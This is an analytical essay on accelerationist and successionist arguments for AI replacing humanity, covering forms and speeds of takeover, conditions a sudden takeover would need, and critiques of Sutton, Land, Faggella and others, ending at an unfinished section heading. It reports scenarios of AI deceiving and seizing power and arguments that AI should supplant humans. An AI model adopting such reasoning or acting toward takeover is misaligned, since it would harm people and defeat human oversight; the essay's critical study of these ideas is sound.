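# The accelerationist case for AI takeover: what it assumes about speed, and the limits critics point to

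## Who the accelerationists are and what a takeover would be

An AI takeover is any process by which AI systems come to hold the decisive power that humans hold now. Most people who write about such a takeover want to prevent it, but a smaller number of technologists and philosophers would welcome it, and some of them want it soon. Their position combines a question of value, whether it would be good for AI to replace humanity, with a question of engineering, economics and politics, whether AI could do so quickly. Answering one doesn't settle the other. Someone can think of AI as humanity's rightful heir and expect the replacement to take a century, and many of the people who think humans could lose control within months think that would be a catastrophe.

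Experts who agree about how fast AI will advance can still disagree about what would happen. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) sorts expert opinion into camps, two of which largely agree about pace. Both expect AI to take over AI research and then surpass the best human minds in every field (artificial superintelligence, or ASI), perhaps within a few years. But one camp expects whoever builds ASI first to keep it under control and dominate everyone else, while the other expects humans to lose control and probably die out or live on without power.

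### Five groups under one name

In debates about AI, accelerationism is the view that AI development should go as fast as possible. It is separate from the far-right doctrine of the same name, which promotes violence to bring on social collapse. Apart from that doctrine's followers, at least five groups are called accelerationist, and some of them do not want speed at all.

The oldest version of the accelerationist case comes from the English philosopher Nick Land. In the 1990s, he and his colleagues at the University of Warwick described capitalism as a force that keeps revolutionising itself until it produces a technological singularity, a point at which machine intelligence surpasses and eliminates humanity.

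Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is an online movement that favours unrestricted technological growth, above all in AI. A pseudonymous Twitter user, Beff Jezos, announced it in May 2022, according to The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*. Forbes revealed in 2023 that the physicist Guillaume Verdon ran the account. Two months after the announcement, Beff Jezos and bayeslord (2022) wrote in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* that e/acc has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate for intelligence and life". This expresses indifference about what carries intelligence forward, not a wish to see humans gone. The next sentence of the notes, reproduced in *Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is good*, predicts that consciousness must move to non-biological hardware to reach the stars, but the two writers attribute this view only to "parts of e/acc". A supporter may want only growth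 and light regulation.

Successionists hold that AI should succeed humanity as the ruling form of intelligence, even at humanity's expense. Sigal Samuel, in Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026), writes that in 2015 Google co-founder Larry Page accused Elon Musk of "speciesism" because Musk did not want digital minds to take over. Samuel also attended an invitation-only symposium that the market researcher Dan Faggella organised in New York in September 2025, on building an AI so good that people would want it to replace them. Staff from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI also attended. Richard Sutton, a leading figure in reinforcement learning (the training of AI by reward), has called succession inevitable and advised against resisting it, according to Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman*. The writer David A. Price calls such people "cheerful apocalyptics",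 according to Landymore's *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind*.

Musk may have changed sides since 2015. In October 2026 he posted that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main system. Torres (2026), in *Would the Singularity Foment War?*, notes that many readers thought Musk was endorsing replacing humans, though he did not say what should happen to the bootloader afterwards.

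Nobody seems to have measured how many successionists there are. Samuel calls the view influential and no longer fringe. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) reports overhearing people in San Francisco say they would accept human extinction if something better followed, but judges the position neither popular nor common. Samuel's impression comes from a gathering of people who already held the view and Teslo's from three weeks of conversations, so neither can replace a survey.

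Advocates of handover want humans to transfer control to AI deliberately, because they think this would serve human interests. In *Against Against Handover*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) separates this from successionism, which he calls "very bad". He compares the state to a service provider. If machines came to supply order and coordination better than politicians do, he argues, people could automate politicians as they might automate rubbish collection. Many in this group are not accelerationists in any useful sense. Alexander, for example, says he tried to help lay out Plan A, a part of the *AI 2040* proposal, which would first give scientists the time and resources to make AI reliably share human aims. The idea became a public quarrel in November 2026, when Mills (2026) reported on it in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* and Anthropic's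 chief executive, Dario Amodei, denied holding any such view. Castro (2026) reported his denial in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*.

The last group, the technology optimists, want fast AI but do not want it to replace humans. In his 2023 "Techno-Optimist Manifesto", the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen looked forward to 50 billion people settling other planets. This group overlaps with e/acc, since Andreessen also named e/acc thinkers among his "patron saints". Other builders of advanced AI are hopeful about the technology but do not want speed regardless of the consequences. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote in late 2026 that people should not accept a "handover" of society and called on the industry to leave its default path, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*.

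### Torres's objection to the label

Émile P. Torres, a persistent critic of Silicon Valley's futurism, thinks this way of sorting people overlooks the largest group. In *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, Torres (2026) argues that most adherents of what Torres calls TESCREAL, an acronym for a family of movements that includes transhumanism, rationalism and longtermism, want posthumans to supplant the human species. They disagree with successionists about who the posthumans should be. Successionists want to build new, autonomous minds that displace people, while the others hope to become posthuman themselves by enhancing their bodies, merging with machines or uploading their brains to computers. Torres cites Sam Altman of OpenAI, who has argued that people will survive superintelligence only by merging with machines, and Amodei, who has written that digital human minds might someday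 help humanity escape its physical limits.

Some people who want posthumans to exist say ordinary humans could live alongside them. Torres calls this the coexistence view, in contrast to the replacement view, and finds it implausible, arguing that posthumans who ran everything would have no use for ordinary humans and would want the resources they consumed.

The objection is right that a tally of self-declared successionists misses many people who want a posthuman future. Its claim that such a future would lead to human extinction is weaker, because it rests on a prediction that powerful beings will not keep less useful ones alive. Anyone who hopes to build those beings with humane values will deny that prediction. Torres concedes that Amodei would probably never say in public that the human species should die out. Journalists have not entirely missed the distinction. At the New York symposium,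 Samuel met both transhumanists, who want some version of humanity to continue, and posthumanists, who want descendants that leave humanity behind. Alexander has the opposite complaint, that critics lump advocates of handover together with successionists. Torres does place Alexander among those who favour extinction.

The disagreement matters for speed as well as for morals, because merging with machines or uploading a mind would require advances in neuroscience and medicine that building a separate AI would not.

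### Three forms of takeover

In a sudden seizure, AI systems take power by force or deceit within days to months, before institutions can respond. Amadori and colleagues describe the classic case, in which a single superintelligent system cooperates at first and then carries out a hostile takeover.

In a consented handover, people deliberately give up some or all of their control. Alexander describes five versions, from weakest to strongest. In the weakest, AI soldiers hold democratic values and refuse to take part in a coup, as human soldiers would now. In a stronger one, a constitutional amendment lets an AI stand for president. In another, each citizen has an AI representative that negotiates and votes for them, and that they can override. In the strongest, which Teslo quotes, people who are convinced that a godlike AI is benevolent ask it to arrange the world as it sees fit. Even the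 weakest version meets the definition of a takeover, or comes close, because AI soldiers would decide whether anyone could overthrow the elected humans who still made the laws. The version with personal representatives may not meet it, so long as citizens use their override and the army obeys the result.

In gradual disempowerment, AI replaces people in the economy, the state and culture over years or decades. Humans lose control without a decisive moment in which anyone seizes it or votes to give it up.

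Automation alone is not a takeover in any of these senses. In a post reproduced in NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'*, Amodei distinguishes AI that drives a car or designs a cancer drug from AI that runs the world. Amadori and colleagues use "replacement doctrine" for the belief that AI will do most human tasks while civilisation carries on, with people still taking part in the economy as owners and consumers. The term does not refer to replacing the human species. Enough automation might still turn into gradual disempowerment, and there is no agreed test for when it would.

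### Three speeds

People arguing about a fast takeover often conflate three speeds. The speed of AI progress is how fast AI systems become more capable. The speed of physical build-out is how fast people or machines can build factories, power stations and robots. The speed of the transfer of control is how fast decision-making power passes from people to AI, which depends on laws, armies, ownership and trust.

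Any of these three can move faster than the others. AI in data centres might improve a great deal in a year when the world's stock of robots barely grew. A coup or a vote could transfer control overnight without a single new factory. Robot factories could multiply for decades while human shareholders and governments kept final control. Measurements of AI progress are therefore weak evidence about the other two speeds without an argument that connects them. Amadori and colleagues report one such argument, that if shortages of computing power or energy came to limit AI research, AI might ease the shortage by speeding up the design and production of better chips.

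### What a sudden and complete replacement needs

People who fear sudden takeovers have written most of the detailed scenarios for them. Proto Thema's *Μπορεί η Tεχνητή Nοημοσύνη να αφανίσει την ανθρωπότητα;* relays two typical examples in Greek from a CNN analysis. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, describes an advanced system that manipulates people into running biological experiments for it. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned of extinction, says the turning point will come when robots can build the infrastructure that produces more robots.

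Accelerationists seldom state a timetable or a route. Musk's post has no date in it, and Sutton's claim that succession is inevitable would hold equally for 2030 and 2300. One explanation fits the analysis in *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, according to which successionist ideologies relieve anxiety about AI by presenting replacement as desirable, heroic or inevitable. None of those descriptions requires an account of how it would happen. Torres makes a similar complaint about the advocates of handover, who in Torres's judgement have not thought hard about the transition. *AI 2040* is a partial exception, and Teslo considers it the most concrete account of handover, but prominent members of the AI safety community wrote it. Part of what an accelerationist has to assume is therefore a reconstruction, and it comes to six conditions:

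1. AI improves itself fast, moving from roughly human ability to far beyond it within months.
2. Machines can do without people. They run and repair the power stations, mines and chip factories on which they depend.
3. Industry grows fast enough to supply those machines in the same short period.
4. No bottleneck remains, a bottleneck being a step that stays slow while others speed up and so limits the pace of the whole.
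5. No effective political resistance stops the process, whether from governments, armies, courts or crowds.
6. AI systems act together. Systems that competed, or that informed on one another to their owners, would not amount to a single successor.

Research by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, lends some support to this list. Reporter.gr's *Έτσι θα τελειώσει ο κόσμος;*, citing the Washington Post, reports that RAND's researchers asked what an AI would need to cause a catastrophe for the whole human species. Their answer included access to systems that act in the physical world and the ability to operate without human support. They added that having one such capability would not make extinction likely. The sixth condition is hard to reconcile with e/acc in particular, because many of its supporters expect AI to turn out best if numerous systems compete in a free market.

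The list is more demanding if the conditions are independent. Suppose, for illustration, that each has a 70 per cent chance of holding. The chance that all six hold is then about 12 per cent (0.7⁶) if they are independent, but 70 per cent if they all hold or fail together. Believers in a sudden transformation tend to think the conditions are linked, since a superintelligence could presumably design better robots, find ways around shortages and outmanoeuvre politicians. Sceptics reply that intelligence does not pour concrete or shorten a trial, so meeting the first condition does little to make the others more likely.

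Weaker forms of takeover need much less:

| Condition | Sudden and complete replacement | Sudden seizure, people still working | Consented handover | Gradual disempowerment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast self-improvement | Needed | Probably needed | Not needed | Not needed |
| Machines that do without people | Needed | Not needed | Not needed | Not needed |
| Fast industrial growth | Needed | Not needed | Not needed | Not needed |
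| No remaining bottleneck | Needed | Only for the steps of the seizure | Not needed | Not needed |
| No effective political resistance | Needed | Needed | Needed, through consent | Needed, over many years |
| AI systems that act together | Needed | Needed if several systems take part | Depends on the arrangement | Not needed |

An AI that seized a government could keep paying or coercing human workers, so most of the physical conditions would no longer be necessary. Voters could also hand power to an AI they trusted while factories were still much like today's. The absence of effective political resistance is the only condition that every form of takeover requires. The computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati, cited by Reporter.gr, objects that catastrophe scenarios treat people as passive onlookers who wait to lose control. His objection has limited force against a seizure that takes days,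 because few people would have time to act. It is stronger against the slow forms, which leave years for a response, although gradual disempowerment gives opponents no single event to rally around.

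## Why some people welcome replacement by AI

People who welcome replacement by AI give reasons that range from parental feeling to physics, and they don't all mean the same thing by "replacement". AI might take over only the decisions, while billions of people live on in comfort. Or it might replace humans entirely, so that anything good or bad that still happened would happen to machines. Some reasons for accepting the loss of control may not justify accepting extinction.

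### AIs as our descendants

The roboticist Hans Moravec called intelligent machines "the children of our minds". In a 1989 article that Truthdig quotes, he cheerfully gave humanity no more than another century and suggested ways to hurry its replacement along. He expected machines to take over their own design and construction, after which they would no longer need the human society that had produced them. His reasoning runs roughly as follows:

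1. Parents normally welcome children who outgrow and outlive them.
2. Intelligent machines will be the children of human minds, because humans will have made them.
3. People should therefore welcome machines that outgrow and outlive humanity.

The economist Robin Hanson has tried to turn this comparison into a literal claim. *Who Are Your "Descendants"?* observes that evolved creatures are reliably wary of rivals that live alongside them, even similar ones, but indulge their descendants, even different ones. Which attitude suits AI depends on what counts as a descendant. Biologists usually mean offspring by DNA, but Hanson draws a broader definition from the general theory of Darwinian selection. Selection favours anything that tends to cause similar future things with the same tendency, and he counts those future things as its descendants. On this definition, people who lead others to behave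 as they do have cultural descendants, even if they pass on no genes. Even a kicked pebble that knocks another in the same direction has a descendant, though a poor one, because the two share few features and friction soon stops the chain.

Because so many things count as descendants, Hanson ranks them. He thinks they most deserve indulgence when they inherit many features, need support, do little harm to other descendants and seem likely to spread widely in many circumstances. He ranks advanced AIs high because they already absorb nearly all the human culture they can, and because he regards DNA as a temporary way of encoding behaviour.

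Several of Hanson's readers objected that the wider definition leaves out whatever makes people care about their children. One wrote that people form attachments to particular humans and to humanity's shared experience, and seldom to descendants as such. Another thought AIs so unlike people that they "might as well be alien invaders". Hanson answers the complaint about the word "descendant" by arguing that culture has driven human evolution more than DNA has for hundreds of thousands of years. He is less convincing on the question of value, because a person can accept that evolved creatures tend to indulge their descendants without feeling any duty towards a new kind of descendant.

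Hanson's own ranking is also less favorable to a fast replacement than to a slow one. An AI that displaced everyone's human children would do great harm to other descendants, and an AI able to run the world alone would hardly need support. Timing affects whether AI systems count as descendants or rivals. Systems that arrived in 200 years would come after everyone now alive, while systems that arrived in five years would live alongside them and might compete with them for land and energy. Hanson expects evolved creatures to be wary in that situation.

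### AI as the next step of cosmic evolution

Other advocates see AI as a stage in the history of the universe. Larry Page has called digital life "the natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution, and he expects a good outcome if people leave digital minds free. The AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber accepts that humans won't remain the crown of creation, but finds grandeur in being a tiny part of a scheme that leads the universe towards higher complexity. Truthdig quotes both men. According to Vox, Verdon, the founder of e/acc, describes the movement as a "meta-religion" based on faith in the universe's drive towards more intelligent systems. He attributes this drive to thermodynamics, saying that matter tends to organise itself into forms that capture and use more energy, from cells to civilisations and eventually AI.

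These positions share a structure:

1. The universe has moved from simple matter to life, and from life to intelligence.
2. Digital minds would continue that movement.
3. Whatever continues the movement is good.
4. People should therefore help to create digital minds, or at least not stand in their way.

The moral case rests entirely on the claim that whatever continues the movement is good, and the history of the universe doesn't support that claim. A trend is not a reason to favour its continuation. Nearly every species that has ever lived has died out, but that is no reason to hasten the next extinction. Richard Sutton avoids this difficulty by describing the coming world as "beyond good and bad", but he can then claim only that succession is inevitable, not that it is desirable.

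Another problem with the thermodynamic version is that physical quantities make poor goals. One standard mathematical measure of complexity is the length of the shortest program that could produce a thing. By that measure, a random string of letters is more complex than a poem of the same length. Entropy, a measure of disorder, is highest in a thin, uniform gas. Perfect order would mean matter at absolute zero, where almost nothing moves. Nobody would call a universe at any of these extremes flourishing. Supporters of e/acc must therefore value something else, such as minds or experience, and they can't derive that value from physics.

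Verdon also has an argument that does not depend on a cosmic trend. In a podcast interview, he compared preferring humans to preferring one's own family, tribe or nation. He also said that humans are badly adapted to other planets, so some other form of life will have to travel to the stars. He may well be right about adaptation, but that only suggests that the settlers of other planets will differ from us, not that they need to replace people on Earth.

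Ginevra Davis makes a more elaborate case in Arena's *The Silicon Man*, where she asks whether building superintelligence could be the meaning of human life. She argues that a finch's curved beak is for cracking nuts, even though nobody designed it, because the need to crack nuts explains why such beaks exist and finches mostly use them for that. Humans might have a purpose in the same sense. Carbon chemistry can start life unaided, whereas silicon is far better suited to computers but can't assemble itself into one. Digital minds could therefore appear only after a carbon-based species became clever enough to build them. If building them is also the most consequential thing humans will ever do, Davis argues, then it is humanity's purpose.

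Davis recognises that having a purpose isn't enough. The philosopher Robert Nozick imagined people discovering that aliens had bred them for food, which would explain why humans exist but wouldn't give anyone a meaning they could accept. Davis therefore requires that the purpose be cosmic in scale, connected with ordinary lives, and good. Superintelligence easily meets the requirement of scale. The connection comes from training data, since a system that learns from nearly everything people have written will carry a small impression of almost everyone who has posted online. Davis calls goodness the "most tenuous" part of her case. She argues that being made of carbon gives humans no special access to moral truth, so there is no prior reason to expect worse judgement from digital minds, and much smarter minds might discover what goodness is.

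The lack of a reason to expect bad judgement is not a reason to expect good judgement. Davis accepts that an indifferent superintelligence could destroy humanity much as builders destroy ant colonies, and she describes creating a superintelligence as an act of trust and hope. The finch comparison is also weaker than it looks. Beaks have the function of cracking nuts because finches that cracked nuts well left more offspring. No human ancestor left more offspring by building a superintelligence, so if humans build one, it will be a by-product of their evolution.

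Davis starts with Elon Musk's idea of humanity as a "biological bootloader", which began as a warning. In 2014, he hoped that humanity was not merely a bootloader for digital superintelligence, and in April 2025 he wrote that it increasingly appeared to be one. In an October 2026 post, he recast the idea as a possible success, though he still warns about the risks of AI, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence Could Mean Success* (2026). Musk's attitude to the forecast has changed over twelve years while the forecast itself has hardly changed, which shows that it does little to settle whether the outcome would be good.

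### AI as a better successor

Dan Faggella, who organised the New York symposium, supplies a standard of value that the cosmic arguments lack. He told the audience that perhaps nothing in the universe is rarer or more precious than the flame of consciousness, by which he means the ability to have experiences and to matter morally. Humanity, in his image, is the torch that carries this flame for now. His argument, as Vox reports it, has this form:

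1. The flame matters more than the species that carries it.
2. AI may be able to spread the flame much further than humans can, and to create forms of bliss and moral value that humans could never imagine.
3. If it can, humans should let it, even if they do not survive.

Faggella calls an AI that people would have reason to want in their place a "worthy successor". His argument implies that such an AI must be conscious and must keep expanding what is possible and valuable. He calls what should expand "potentia", roughly the whole range of powers by which living things survive and develop. An AI that lacked either trait would give him no reason to step aside.

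The philosopher Derek Shiller, whom Truthdig also quotes, makes a stricter argument. If people will soon be able to create artificial beings with whatever physical and psychological traits they choose, they could give those beings better lives than humans have. Since humans use resources that could support those better lives, Shiller concludes that "we should engineer our extinction". He treats lives as interchangeable, so that a better new life makes up for the loss of a human one. Anyone who thinks that morality is primarily about what we owe to people who already exist, or that a family line matters to those who belong to it, will reject that assumption.

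Even someone who accepts the reasoning has to worry that the successor will be unworthy. In *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024), Scott Alexander writes that he originally thought an unbridgeable difference in values separated people like Page from people like Musk, but then realised he could imagine futures that would put him on either side. In one, AIs have recognisable hopes, art and political squabbles, and settle the galaxy while remembering humans fondly. In the other, an unconscious machine built to maximise paperclips kills everyone and turns the galaxy into paperclips. Alexander expects something between the two by default.

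How much of what people value would survive replacement by AI depends on whether the AI would have consciousness, individuality and an interest in art. Consciousness might come with any sufficiently capable mind, or only with a few ways of processing information. In humans it seems to go together with brain waves, and existing AI systems have nothing like them. Millions of copies of one model might resemble a hive mind more than a nation of individuals. Any powerful AI would study physics, because physics helps with almost every goal, but music and art may depend on quirks of human psychology that a ruthlessly optimised system would lack. Alexander doesn't think merging with AI would preserve these qualities. For about ten years after Deep Blue beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov, teams of humans and computers could beat computers alone. Now the human adds nothing, and he expects the same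 of mergers between people and AI.

Successionists reply that brain tissue has no special ingredient that produces moral value, so sophisticated artificial agents will matter morally too. They may be right, but this is a prediction about minds that nobody has built, and nobody has a reliable test for machine consciousness. Verdon relies on the prediction as much as Faggella does. He has agreed that the consciousness e/acc wants to preserve need not be human, but the successor would still have to be conscious. If the prediction is wrong, the galaxy might fill with activity that nobody experiences. Alexander concludes that people should first do the work of making a successor they could be proud of, which he thinks is the same work that would let them trust it with humanity's fate. His conclusion is a reason to take time, even though he is open to a future that isn't human.

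### Whether people may prefer their own kind

Alexander would still resist some successors even if they were conscious, individual and curious. He imagines an alien fleet coming to kill all humans and take the Earth's resources. The aliens are more advanced than we are and have hopes and dreams like ours, but he bets that even Page would want humanity to defend itself if it could. Alexander finds it strange to call this speciesism, much as it would be strange to call Native Americans racist for not wanting English colonists to wipe them out. He appeals to rights to life, liberty and property, which hold against superior beings as well as equals. This objection applies only to replacement by force, and he would be much more willing to accept a successor that didn't use it.

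Sigal Samuel's objection in Vox applies even to peaceful replacement. She argues that value is always value to someone, and that humans are valuable to humans. Most parents would refuse to exchange their child for a cleverer and kinder one, and they wouldn't need to prove that their own child was objectively better. Likewise, people can want humanity to continue without first convincing a neutral judge that it deserves to. Samuel is open to some changes in the species. She points out that humans have always altered themselves, for example through farmed diets that reshaped their jaws and algorithms that now reshape their attention, and she thinks humanism needs a better account of which changes to accept.

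Successionists reply that preferring one's own kind has excused some of the worst treatment of outsiders in history, and that much moral progress has consisted of caring about more kinds of beings. An AI could also claim the same right to favour AIs. These are good reasons not to mistreat conscious machines, but poor reasons for humans to disappear. When people extended moral concern to women, other races or animals, they did not ask those who already had it to give up their place in the world.

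### Land's rejection of human interests

Page, Shiller and Faggella all try to show that replacement would be good, but Nick Land rejects the human standards for judging it. Vincent Lê, in *The no-human future* (2026), traces Land's apparently contradictory positions to a single motive, an attack on the belief that reality revolves around people. On this view, all humans die, and none of their beliefs, values and ideals will truly survive. Around 1988, Land thought that revolt against capitalism was the best way to dispel this belief. By 1993, he had begun to think that capitalism's own technology would do so more thoroughly, since the likely arrival of superintelligence makes human intelligence look limited and accidental.

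An argument for siding with the machines can be drawn from this:

1. Human values have no authority beyond humanity.
2. Technology that capitalism drives forward will destroy the illusion of their authority more completely than any human movement could.
3. Someone who wants to see the world without illusions should therefore side with that technology, whatever it does to people.

Andreessen believes the opposite about the same machine, which he thinks works for humanity and may be "the most pro-human thing there is".

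Land's argument appeals to the wish to be free of illusions, which is itself a human value. If human values have no authority, this one has none either, and the argument gives nobody a reason to side with anything. Land's defenders can answer that he describes a process and doesn't recommend it. He also thinks that people have less and less time to decide anything about it. Reading him as only describing the process avoids the contradiction, but it leaves his argument without a reason to speed the process up.

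### Why the idea appeals to people

Some critics argue that successionism spreads because it eases psychological tensions, whether or not it is true. Many people who build AI know the arguments that it is dangerous, yet they want to see themselves as heroes. They may also feel sad about becoming obsolete, dread extinction, want to be on the winning side, and remember that technology has usually made life better.

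Explaining belief in succession by people's motives, such as justifying a career in AI, is useful as a warning to those who find the belief flattering, but weak as an argument against it. Some people who sympathise with succession don't work in AI, and others apparently held similar views before they had an AI career to justify. The same kind of explanation also fits fear of AI, since believing in a coming catastrophe can make people feel they possess a momentous secret. Critics answer that few philosophers endorse the popular forms of successionism and that those who examine them find clear mistakes. That may be correct, but showing it requires assessing the arguments rather than the motives of the people who accept them.

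### What would make replacement urgent

None of the arguments for replacement requires it to happen by a certain time. Davis imagines aliens discovering humanity's AI successors in 10,000 years, and her case would be just as strong if it were 20,000. Faggella's criteria are, if anything, a reason to go slowly, because a builder in a hurry has less chance to find out whether a successor is conscious. Even if replacement would be good, concluding that sooner would be better requires a further premise about the harm of waiting.

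Delaying a civilisation's spread through space may waste time and energy. Stars burn whether or not anyone uses their light, and each year of delay means that some possible lives never happen. In his essay "Astronomical Waste", the philosopher Nick Bostrom estimated that a civilisation spread across space could support far more than 10²³ human lives. He concluded that even a small reduction in the risk of extinction is worth a long delay, because a delay would lose only a small part of that future while extinction would lose all of it.

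If a civilisation could use the resources of space for *T* years, and a delay of *d* years reduces the risk of extinction by *r*, then the delay loses about *d*/*T* of the future and saves about *r* of it. Waiting is worthwhile if *r* is greater than *d*/*T*. If *T* is a billion years, a ten-year delay is worthwhile if it cuts the risk by more than one part in 100 million, and a cut of one percentage point would justify waiting up to ten million years. Accelerationists who appeal to the vastness of the cosmic future are therefore using a scale on which a delay loses almost nothing.

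Some accelerationists reply that Bostrom's argument applies better to an asteroid than to AI. An asteroid might destroy every being that could ever have settled space, whereas an AI that destroyed humanity would presumably survive and could build a civilisation and spread through space itself. Its takeover would be a disaster for the eight billion people alive, but it would replace Earth's civilisation rather than end it. If the AI's future were worth as much as ours, the enormous number of future lives would no longer be a reason for caution.

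The case for delay then depends on *s*, the value of the AI's future as a share of the value of a human future. Reducing the risk of replacement by *r* saves only *r* × (1 − *s*). If *s* is exactly 1, this is zero and no delay is worthwhile on these grounds. But if *s* is 0.99, reducing the risk by one percentage point still justifies a delay of 100,000 years. The reply therefore works only for someone who is almost certain that the AI's future would be as good as ours, and Alexander's doubts about consciousness and art are reasons to be less certain. Successionists may think that *s* is greater than 1, which would make delay a loss. Even they should accept a ten-year delay if it improved the successor by more than about one part in 100 million.

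A more sceptical reply is that nobody can predict effects over such periods. Experts disagree about what a housing policy will do in 20 or 30 years, so claims about the next billion years deserve little weight. Delaying AI might only postpone the same AI-controlled world, and any improvement might fade over time. This objection is as strong against Faggella's hope that AI will carry consciousness across the universe as it is against Bostrom's calculation, so an accelerationist can't use it to reject the calculation and still rely on that hope.

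Another argument against waiting is that humans might destroy themselves first. If nuclear war or an engineered disease is likely to end humanity anyway, AI could be the only intelligence from Earth to survive. This is a reason to hurry only if each year of waiting brings more danger from other causes than an extra year of careful work would remove. The AI would also have to be self-sufficient before the disaster, or it would stop working soon after the people who ran its power stations died.

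The remaining argument for haste concerns people alive today. Roughly 60 million people die each year, mostly from disease and old age. If advanced AI would quickly provide cures, delaying it would lead to deaths it could have prevented. People who make this argument can still accept some delay. One proposal is to accept a one-year delay if it would cut the risk of extinction by ten percentage points, but to refuse a ten-year delay that would cut it by only one. The first delay would prevent 800 million expected deaths (10% of eight billion people), far more than the 60 million who die in a year. The second would prevent 80 million, far fewer than the 600 million who would die in ten years. The break-even point is a reduction of about 0.75 percentage points for each year of delay.

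That figure assumes that AI would prevent every death as soon as it arrived, which is too generous. Medical progress needs factories, equipment and supply chains as well as discoveries. More spending on medical research in 1925 would not have put MRI scanners in hospitals, because the scanners needed industries that didn't yet exist, such as large plants for liquefying helium. If AI prevented only a fifth of deaths in its first years, a reduction of 0.15 percentage points would justify a year's delay. Older people also have much more to gain from speed than younger people. An 80-year-old in a rich country has roughly a one in 20 chance of dying within a year, whereas a 20-year-old's chance is around one in 1,000 or lower.

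People who favour speed usually doubt that delay would reduce the risk by even these amounts. They think the risk of extinction is already very low, and they point out that aeroplanes, lifts and anaesthesia became safer because people used them, noticed what went wrong and fixed it. This approach works well when early failures are survivable and society has time to respond between them, but an AI takeover might not meet either condition. The examples therefore support steady development more clearly than going as fast as possible.

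The best reason for haste is that faster AI progress could save people alive today, but that isn't a reason to replace them. Anyone who accepts this argument should regard a takeover that killed those people as a disaster. Some of its supporters welcome a peaceful AI takeover, in which AI systems gain legal rights and acquire power through trade and voluntary agreement, and object only to a violent one. Their position is consistent, but the benefits they expect come from faster medical progress and economic growth, and people could have those even if the transfer of control took a century or never happened.

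## The claim that nobody can stop it

Many accelerationists don't try to convince everyone that replacement by AI would be good, because they think opposition will make no difference. If they are right, no effective political resistance will appear, which removes one obstacle to any form of takeover. The claim also relieves the people who build AI of much of their responsibility, because people have no duty to prevent something that can't be prevented.

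"Inevitable" can mean that something will happen eventually, or that it will happen soon whatever anyone does. The case for a fast takeover depends on the second meaning, but most arguments for inevitability support only the first.

### Sutton's four steps

Richard Sutton gave the most explicit argument in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Patel's *Richard Sutton*. He considers succession to "digital intelligence or augmented humans" inevitable for four reasons:

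1. No government or organisation gives humanity a single point of view, and people do not agree on how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They will not stop at the human level, but will go on to superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent things around will gain resources and power.

He made the same four points in a speech in September 2025 and urged his audience to embrace the outcome with courage and pride, according to the Shanghai government's *AI fear exaggerated* (2025).

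Few people would dispute that nobody speaks for humanity at present. But holding back one technology only requires those able to build it to agree about that technology, not about how to run the world, and only a few companies can train the most capable AI models. Sutton also wants humanity to stay without a central authority. In *The future of AI*, the abstract of a talk, he advises people to avoid centralised control based on fear and to seek decentralised cooperation. Following his advice would make AI harder to stop, so the premise that nobody speaks for humanity is partly a recommendation.

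The predictions that researchers will understand intelligence and then go beyond the human level are also empirical. They are plausible but undated. Sutton thinks that large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT and Claude, are a dead end because they imitate what people have written instead of learning from experience. On his view, succession depends on a different method prevailing. The prediction that researchers won't stop also depends on nobody being able to stop them, so it adds little to the point about humanity's lack of a common authority.

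The argument depends on the claim that power flows to the most intelligent. Without that claim, it shows only that the world will contain superintelligent machines, which people might own and direct as they do data centres. The best evidence for the claim is the position of other animals. Chimpanzees are stronger than people, but they survive only where people let them. However, chimpanzees did not design humans, test them or decide which tools they could have, as people do with AI. Among humans, intelligence and power are only loosely linked. Sutton remarks that most people have no influence over who controls atom bombs or nation states, and those who do control them did not get there simply by being the most intelligent. His claim may hold when the gap in intelligence is very large and the more intelligent party has its own goals and the freedom to pursue them, but people who work on controlling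 AI are trying to prevent those circumstances.

The conclusion also covers more than the replacement of humanity. Sutton counts augmented humans as successors, so a future run by people with enhanced brains would prove him right. Patel accepts all four steps and still wants to influence what kind of succession happens. He points out that the Industrial Revolution and the Bolshevik Revolution were both changes, and that a Russian unhappy with the tsar would have had good reason to ask which kind of change to expect. Sutton agrees that people should try to make the future good, and he thinks it very important that change be voluntary. But a change is voluntary only if people can refuse it, and if enough of them can refuse succession, it isn't inevitable. He could answer that individuals may opt out while the rest of the world moves on, as someone can live without a phone in a society that depends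 on phones, but those individuals would still live under powers they had not chosen.

### Land on the time left to decide

Land (2017), in *A Quick-and-Dirty Introduction to Accelerationism*, argues that people might fail to resist, even if they agreed they should, because they assume there will always be time to think, since there always has been. Land believes the time available for decisions is shrinking, and that institutions have already reached the point where doing anything "would take too long".

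Land's explanation relies on two kinds of feedback. A thermostat, or the governor on a steam engine, corrects deviations to keep a system steady. Commerce and industry do the opposite, he argues, because each stimulates the other and growth produces more growth. Institutions that work at a constant speed fall further behind. Suppose a legislature needs 24 months to pass a law and put it into effect. The law arrives two generations late if a new generation of AI appears every 12 months, and eight generations late if one appears every three months.

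The weak part of the case is that this calculation holds the legislature's speed fixed. Governments can write rules in advance that take effect once AI reaches a given level. They can also slow the technology down. *AI leaders beg* (Ya Libnan, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei of Anthropic wants Congress to make companies wait 60 to 90 days before they use a new model to develop the next one. Such a rule would set a minimum time for each cycle of AI-assisted development.

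Land's version is hard to test because he doesn't say when time runs out. He allows for "retardations, partial compensations, or inhibitions", so a delay of six weeks or six years would fit his account. He may be right that decisions are falling behind events, but only the length of the delays can show whether people have lost the ability to decide.

### Mechanize and the fixed course of technology

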